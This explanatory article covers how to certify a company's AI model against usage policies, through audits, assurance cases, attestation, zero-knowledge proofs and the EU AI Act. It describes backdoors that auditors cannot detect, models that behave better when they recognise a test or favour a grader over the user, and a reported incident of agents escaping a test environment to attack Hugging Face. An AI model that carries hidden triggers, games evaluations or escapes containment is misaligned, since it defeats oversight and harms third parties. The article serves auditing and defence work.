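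One construction uses a *digital signature*. The holder of a secret key can compute a valid code for any message, and anyone can check the code with a public key, but producing a valid code without the secret key is infeasible. The trainer starts with an ordinary model h and adds a check:

1. Treat one part of the input x as a message and another part as a code.
2. If the code is a valid signature of the message, give the answer the trainer wants.
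3. Otherwise, give the ordinary answer h(x).

An auditor's tests will almost never contain a valid code. If one code in 2¹²⁸ is valid, an auditor guessing a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to find one. Seeing someone else's valid code doesn't help with a new message, because each message needs its own signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training method has a backdoored version that an auditor cannot distinguish from the honest one by querying the model with a feasible amount of computation. The proof assumes the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem shows that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so.

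An auditor with the weights might notice the signature check, which this construction doesn't try to hide, but they still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone with all the weights and training data. In it, the trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs. This result assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer of random features.

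#### Later results

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the full-weights result to networks with many layers. The trainer keeps a secret list of numbers z. For any input x, the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z, and nobody without z can feasibly find such a pair. Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could hardly tell an honest network from a backdoored one. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed into 100, this limit is about 1 percent.

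The theorem requires a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs. Ordinary language models learn their first layer, so the theorem doesn't cover the company's assistant. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss a 2024 construction that covers some language models. But even the honest versions of those models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and the method is far too inefficient for practical use.

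An attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct the trigger condition from as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The model learned to recognise triggers from examples, so the auditor can repeat that training to learn them too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. But the auditor needs some real triggers to start with, perhaps from an earlier incident, and the method doesn't reveal whether a model has a backdoor.

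It is sometimes possible to disable a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their methods build on the idea of asking disguised questions. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function, so that

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To get the answer for an input x, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x, so a trigger in x has no effect. This works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and nobody knows of one for deciding whether an email contains personal data.

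A gate still enforces the transfer cap if the model has a backdoor, because it blocks any payment over the cap, whatever prompted the request. The salary rule has no such protection while everyone uses the fine-tuned model, and a backdoor could also make the model disguise a salary so that a filter misses it. The certificate would have to include the assumption that nobody planted a backdoor.

### When a model recognises the test

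Even without a secret code, a model can behave differently for an auditor because it may notice signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient temptation. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, lists this *evaluation awareness* in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) as one of three main limits of testing a finished model from outside. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. The joint work also found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as *reinforcement learning*, or training by reward, continues. Such a model might follow the company's policy more carefully when it thinks someone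 is grading it.

How much this weakens a pass depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests, never breaks the rule in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Then only (1 − r)n of n tests measure its normal behaviour, and if all n are clean, the 95 percent upper bound on its violation rate in use is about

3 / ((1 − r)n).

For the 2,995 clean tests that would otherwise support a rate of at most 0.1 percent, the bound changes as follows.

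| Tests that the model recognises | Tests that measure normal behaviour | Upper bound on violations in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 50% | About 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | About 300 | 1% |
| 99% | About 30 | 9.5% |
| All | None | No bound |

The auditor can't work out r from clean results, because a pass looks the same whether or not the model recognised the test. The model's written reasoning may show that it did. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the mentions could underestimate r. As a second check, the auditor can compare test results with logs of real use. If violations are much more common in the logs, the tests are a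 poor guide to real use, whether or not test recognition is the cause.

Test recognition doesn't weaken a proof about the transfer gate, which adds up payments the same way during tests and in use. But test recognition can affect the personal-data rule. If the assistant writes unusually careful emails during tests, violations collected from those tests may not resemble the ones that occur in use, so the guard's threshold may be wrong.

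### The case for more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Because auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, they have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss unusual failures. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the company's assistant refuses to state a salary, queries don't reveal whether the network lacks the information, declined to give it, or produced it before a filter removed it. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

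With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from doing this kind of calculation on openly available models. The auditor can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether it still has an ability it normally doesn't show.

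Activations can provide evidence that answers alone can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier can't tell a user's politics from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of harmless answers. An auditor could test the calendar rule in the same way, by checking whether a classifier can tell from the activations why a slot is busy. Failing to find this information wouldn't prove compliance, because a better classifier might find it.

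Information about development can be more useful than any test of the model. For the salary rule, a list of the fine-tuning documents would immediately show the auditor that the company had trained the assistant on salaries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access. Queries give concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper also argues that query results faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is less convincing if the model can recognise a test. It leaves open when auditors need more access, and for the company this depends on the rule. An auditor can use queries to check how an assistant answers typical questions about salaries, but needs information about the bank connections to verify that every payment passes through the gate.

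#### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that an audit could leak their weights or trade secrets, and that leaked information could help people misuse a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some safety information private, including that details about computing resources and training are commercially sensitive.

Casper and colleagues think developers can make the security risks of giving auditors access manageable. An auditor can prepare analyses on a mock version of the model, then run them on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. For fuller access, the auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and legal penalties already bind financial auditors and could bind auditors of models too. Casper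 and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

Even if an auditor can't download the weights, some measurements that look harmless could let the auditor reconstruct them. A developer may therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse a request, but it could use the same reason to avoid scrutiny. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for resolving such disputes.

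### Auditors inside AI companies

In July 2026, agents based on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim explain that OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, but the agents got out through a registry of software packages, the one component with limited internet access. Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor with staff-level access could have asked about every route to the internet, but might still have missed this one because the agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities.

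In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what was redacted. According to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

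METR published its first reports under this kind of access on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

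A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That METR could publish this disagreement is some evidence of its independence.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.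 The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Without that access, an assessor hired to review a set of tests can draw conclusions about those tests but may not be able to follow a lead elsewhere in the company.

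These assessments concern the developers' models and safety practices, so the company can't use them as evidence that its assistant follows the five rules. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims, and the company's auditor can use the same method. To test the claim that every payment passes through the gate, the auditor could ask for a list of all accounts and passwords that can reach the bank, attempt a small payment with each, and compare the bank's statement with the gate's log. If the company withheld part of the list, the auditor should disclose that in the report, because the test covered only the connections the company chose to show.

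## Writing the certificate and renewing it when rules change

The company's evidence for its five rules now includes proofs about the gate, an error rate for the guard model, test results, and arguments about which data each part of the system receives. A certificate has to tie each piece of evidence to exact versions of the system and the policy. Otherwise, nobody can tell which pieces still apply after an amendment or a software update.

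### What the certificate has to name

| Item | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weight files, the standing instructions, and the settings for random word choice |
| Gate and tools | Hashes of the gate's program, its Cedar rules and the guard model; the guard's threshold; every tool and account the assistant can use |
| Policy | Version and date, with the approved meaning of terms such as "a day" |
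| Inputs and users | Employees who log in through the company's own app and write in English |
| Evidence | The proofs, calibration and tests for each rule, with dates |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to apply |
| Expiry | The events and dates that end the certificate |

Changing a single weight changes the file's hash. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers, the company can't compute the hash and has to rely on the developer's version name.

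The entry about users matters because a guard calibrated on English emails has no known error rate for Polish ones.

Some events, such as a new tool, a second connection to the bank or a confirmed leak, should immediately void part of the certificate. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking these "invalidation events", along with changed assumptions and remaining unknowns. Older assurance methods depend on the system and the evidence staying fairly stable and on people managing each change, but AI agents can change too fast for anyone to update the documents by hand. A program can detect some of these changes by comparing the current hashes with those in the certificate. The guard's calibration also needs an expiry date, because the mix of emails can shift gradually without any event that a program would detect.

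### The argument from evidence to claims

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which concrete evidence supports the lowest claims, and those claims support the ones above them. For the transfer cap, the top claim is that the assistant never pays one recipient more than 5,000 dollars a day. It rests on four lower claims:

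1. The gate allows a payment only if it keeps the day's total within the cap. (Evidence: a proof.)
2. Every payment passes through the gate. (Evidence: an audit of all accounts and passwords that can reach the bank.)
3. The total that the gate reads includes every earlier payment. (Evidence: tests with several payments at once.)
4. The bank pays the approved amount exactly once. (Evidence: tests with lost connections.)

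The top claim can fail if any of these is false. Suppose an auditor accepts the proof, is 95 percent confident in each of the other three claims, and treats the doubts as independent. The auditor's confidence that all three are true is then 0.95³, or about 86 percent. More work on the bank connection might raise this figure, but a more elaborate proof wouldn't.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and may leave out a claim without noticing. If they had forgotten the fourth claim, the argument would still look complete, even though the bank could pay twice. A reviewer should therefore try to describe a violation that could happen even if every listed claim were true.

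*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for such arguments, including one for systems that their owners keep updating and redeploying. The company can similarly reuse its own argument when the cap changes. It needs a new proof for the first claim, but its evidence about the bank connection still applies.

### A certificate for the five rules

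Suppose the company calculates meeting offers in a separate run that receives only free and busy slots. Suppose it also lets only the personnel department use the fine-tuned model and gives everyone else the developer's original model. Its certificate could then contain these rows.

| Rule | Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer cap | The assistant pays no recipient more than 5,000 dollars in a calendar day | Proof about the gate, tests of the bank connection | Every payment passes through the gate, and the ledger is current | That the money goes to the right supplier |
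| Personal data | The gate misses at most 1% of violating emails on average | Lookup in the approved list, guard threshold set on 999 labelled violations | Future violations resemble the labelled ones | Emails written to deceive the guard |
| Withdrawal | The assistant sends no message after the user withdraws access | Proof about the gate, tests of the login system | The gate learns of a withdrawal immediately | Messages sent before the withdrawal |
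| Calendar | Offers don't depend on why a slot is busy | The run that makes offers never receives the reasons | No reason reaches that run through email or memory | What colleagues can infer from the busy times themselves |
| Salaries | Only the personnel department can learn salaries in the internal records from the assistant | Other users get the original model, and document search checks permissions | The developer never received the payroll records, and no unchecked text passes from the personnel department's model to other users | Salaries published elsewhere, and guesses from job titles |

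The personal-data claim is much weaker than the others. If the assistant proposes 500 violating emails a year, up to five could get through on average. The company therefore shouldn't shorten the certificate to "the assistant complies with our policy".

### Renewal after a policy change or a model update

Changing the policy affects different evidence than changing the model. For example, management might lower the cap to 2,000 dollars and remove an insurance broker from the approved list, or the company might keep the policy but replace the original model with the developer's newer one.

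| Rule | New cap, broker removed | New model, same policy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer cap | Run the solver checks and test payments around 2,000 dollars | Keep the proof, retest the connections and look for ways around the gate |
| Personal data | Test the new list and recalibrate the guard | Recalibrate on emails that the new model writes |
| Withdrawal | Keep the evidence | Keep the proof, retest the connections |
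| Calendar | Keep the evidence | Check that the new model still receives only free and busy slots |
| Salaries | Keep the evidence | Check what the developer trained on, and fine-tune again for the personnel department |

#### The lower cap and the shorter list

For the cap, the solver confirms that the new rule allows no payment that the old one blocked. But a mistyped cap of 200 dollars would pass the same check, so the company also has to update its list of requirements. The new requirements are that no permitted payment takes the total above 2,000 dollars and that a first payment of exactly 2,000 dollars is still possible.

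The new cap should take effect at midnight, when every total is zero, because the proof that a total stays within the cap assumes that it starts within the cap. If the new cap starts at noon and a supplier received 3,500 dollars that morning, the day's total already exceeds it. The gate can block further payments but can't undo the earlier ones.

Removing the broker changes the approved list but not the text of the Cedar rule. A solver that compares the old and new texts will report that they are equivalent, so the company needs a separate test that the gate uses the new list. That test is easy, but the change also affects the guard. While the broker was approved, emails to it needed no judgment. Now the guard has to find personal data in them, and the labelled violations may include no similar emails.

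Suppose employees keep asking the assistant to send the broker insurance forms, and these make up half of all violations. If the guard misses 10 percent of the forms and 1 percent of other violations, its overall miss rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

The company can recalibrate with examples of the forms or block all email to the broker. Blocking all email needs no calibration, but it also stops harmless messages.

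Neither amendment requires a change to the model. A rule that let personnel staff learn salaries but not colleagues' medical absences might require one if the fine-tuned model had learned both. The company couldn't give staff access to only the salaries by choosing who may use the model. To guarantee compliance, it would have to stop using the fine-tuned model or train a replacement without the medical records.

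#### The newer model

The proof about the gate still holds after a model update because it covers any sequence of proposed payments. Its assumptions need to be rechecked, though, since a more capable model might find a way around the gate to the bank that the old model never tried.

The guard's calibration no longer holds, even though nobody has changed the guard. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, gives a similar example from a hospital. One AI system estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the engineers validated the alarm system with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse.

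For the salary rule, the company needs to know whether the developer trained the newer model on any of the company's conversations, since some may have contained salaries. The personnel department's version also needs new fine-tuning, because an adapter trained for the old weights doesn't fit the new ones.

### Confirming that the certified system is running

A customer can't tell from the certificate whether the company is running the certified system. The company might have replaced the model since certification or switched off the gate to save time. Signed logs, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence of which system is running.

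#### Signed logs

The gate can sign each log entry with a secret key and include a hash of the previous entry. The customer can then detect whether someone without the key has altered or deleted an entry. But a company that controls the key can sign a false entry or leave a payment out of the log.

Signatures are harder to forge when the signing keys are stored in secure hardware. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an auditor who receives these signatures and logs of all the software and data used has evidence that the software ran as claimed in a particular computing environment. The auditor still has to compare the logged actions with the policy.

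#### Hardware attestation

A *trusted execution environment* is a region of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. *Attestation* is a signed statement from the hardware about what runs there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses it to prove that a particular guard handled a request:

1. The hardware computes a hash m of the guard program when it starts.
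2. The program processes an input x and returns a response r.
3. The hardware signs a document that contains m and Hash(x, r).
4. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published program, and recomputes Hash(x, r).

The developer's agent loads after the hardware has computed the hash m, so the document identifies the guard but not the agent. This is useful for a developer who wants to keep the agent secret. If a certificate names the weights, however, the hash has to include the model file, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that not all deployments do this.

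A valid document shows which program ran, but not whether the program is any good. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that even a matching hash is informative only if someone has audited the source code and can rebuild an identical program from it. If the gate contained the mistranslated cap, which limits each transfer separately, the hardware would still sign a valid document. The document also wouldn't reveal a second bank connection on another computer.

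The customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer as well, and attackers may be able to learn secrets from physical traces such as power use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence also depends on an up-to-date list of approved hashes. After the cap falls to 2,000 dollars, a customer with the old list would accept the outdated gate and reject the correct one.

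#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that particular weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The certificate contains a *commitment* c, a value that fixes the weights but doesn't disclose them. For an input x and an answer y, the company proves that it knows weights w such that

Commit(w) = c and f_w(x) = y.

The customer doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer, but the company needs a great deal of computation to produce the proof. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method by Chen and colleagues that took about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) per token for LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days if each token needed its own pass. The actual time may be shorter, because a single pass over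 a finished text gives the model's predictions at every position, so one proof could cover many tokens.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, with a 183-kilobyte proof that the customer could check in 2.4 seconds. The paper's own protocol is far faster, taking 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation and 12 milliseconds to verify it, but its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes. The proof also discloses part of the model, because it contains weights as well as activations along a path through the network. The protocol's security depends on different computations leaving distinguishable activations, an assumption with weaker support than standard cryptography provides.

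*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately. For 12 layers, the number in the smallest GPT-2 model, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. But producing them takes minutes, so the method is meant for audits and important individual decisions, not live conversation.

The company could therefore prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. It would first commit to all its inputs and answers, and the auditor would then choose which to check. If the company had used the wrong model for 5 percent of answers, 90 random checks would have about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁹⁰) of detecting this. At 388 seconds each, the 90 proofs would take almost ten hours. All these figures are for models much smaller than today's frontier models.

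A proof of inference establishes that the certified weights produced the answer y, but not that y complies with the policy. The proof would be equally valid if y were an employee's salary. Evidence of compliance has to come from elsewhere. For a simple rule like the transfer cap, the company could use a separate cryptographic proof that the payment satisfies the rule.

### What certification means under the EU AI Act

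The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* for *high-risk* AI systems. The assessment shows that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act does not require companies to show that they follow their own usage policies. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment and education (Annex III).

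An assistant that schedules meetings and pays suppliers is probably not high-risk. If the company used the same model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system.

Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, providers of Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools, assess their own conformity without any independent check in every area except biometrics. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards or common specifications. Regulated products follow the procedures in their own product laws.

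#### Standards and deadlines

A provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard and describes the rest as still in development.

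That standard is EN 18286, which became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. A company can follow it and still have a gate that adds payments incorrectly. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as in development.

The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

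#### Whether a new usage policy requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A changed usage policy therefore doesn't automatically require a new assessment, but one may be needed even if the weights stay the same. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

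Lowering the transfer cap would not trigger a reassessment if the assistant isn't high-risk. A new policy that let managers use the assistant to rank job applicants could make the high-risk duties apply, because it would change the assistant's purpose even if the software stayed the same. It is less clear whether those duties apply when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise or compare applications but still do the ranking themselves.

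The hardest cases are those in which limits change but the system's purpose doesn't. CERRE describes an employer that uses a vendor-supplied setting to lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE proposes that official guidance list changes to filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among those that may affect compliance. The proposal isn't law, and the paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) don't settle the matter, since they are non-binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk.

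A provider can reduce the uncertainty by planning for policy changes in the original assessment. For example, it could assess a range of shortlist scores and specify the tests required before anyone selects a new one. A change within that range would then be foreseen, but the provider would need to review any change outside it. Even after a substantial modification, the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, lets providers reuse tests of aspects that the modification doesn't affect. If the certificate records the evidence and assumptions for each rule separately, it is much easier to show which tests can be reused.
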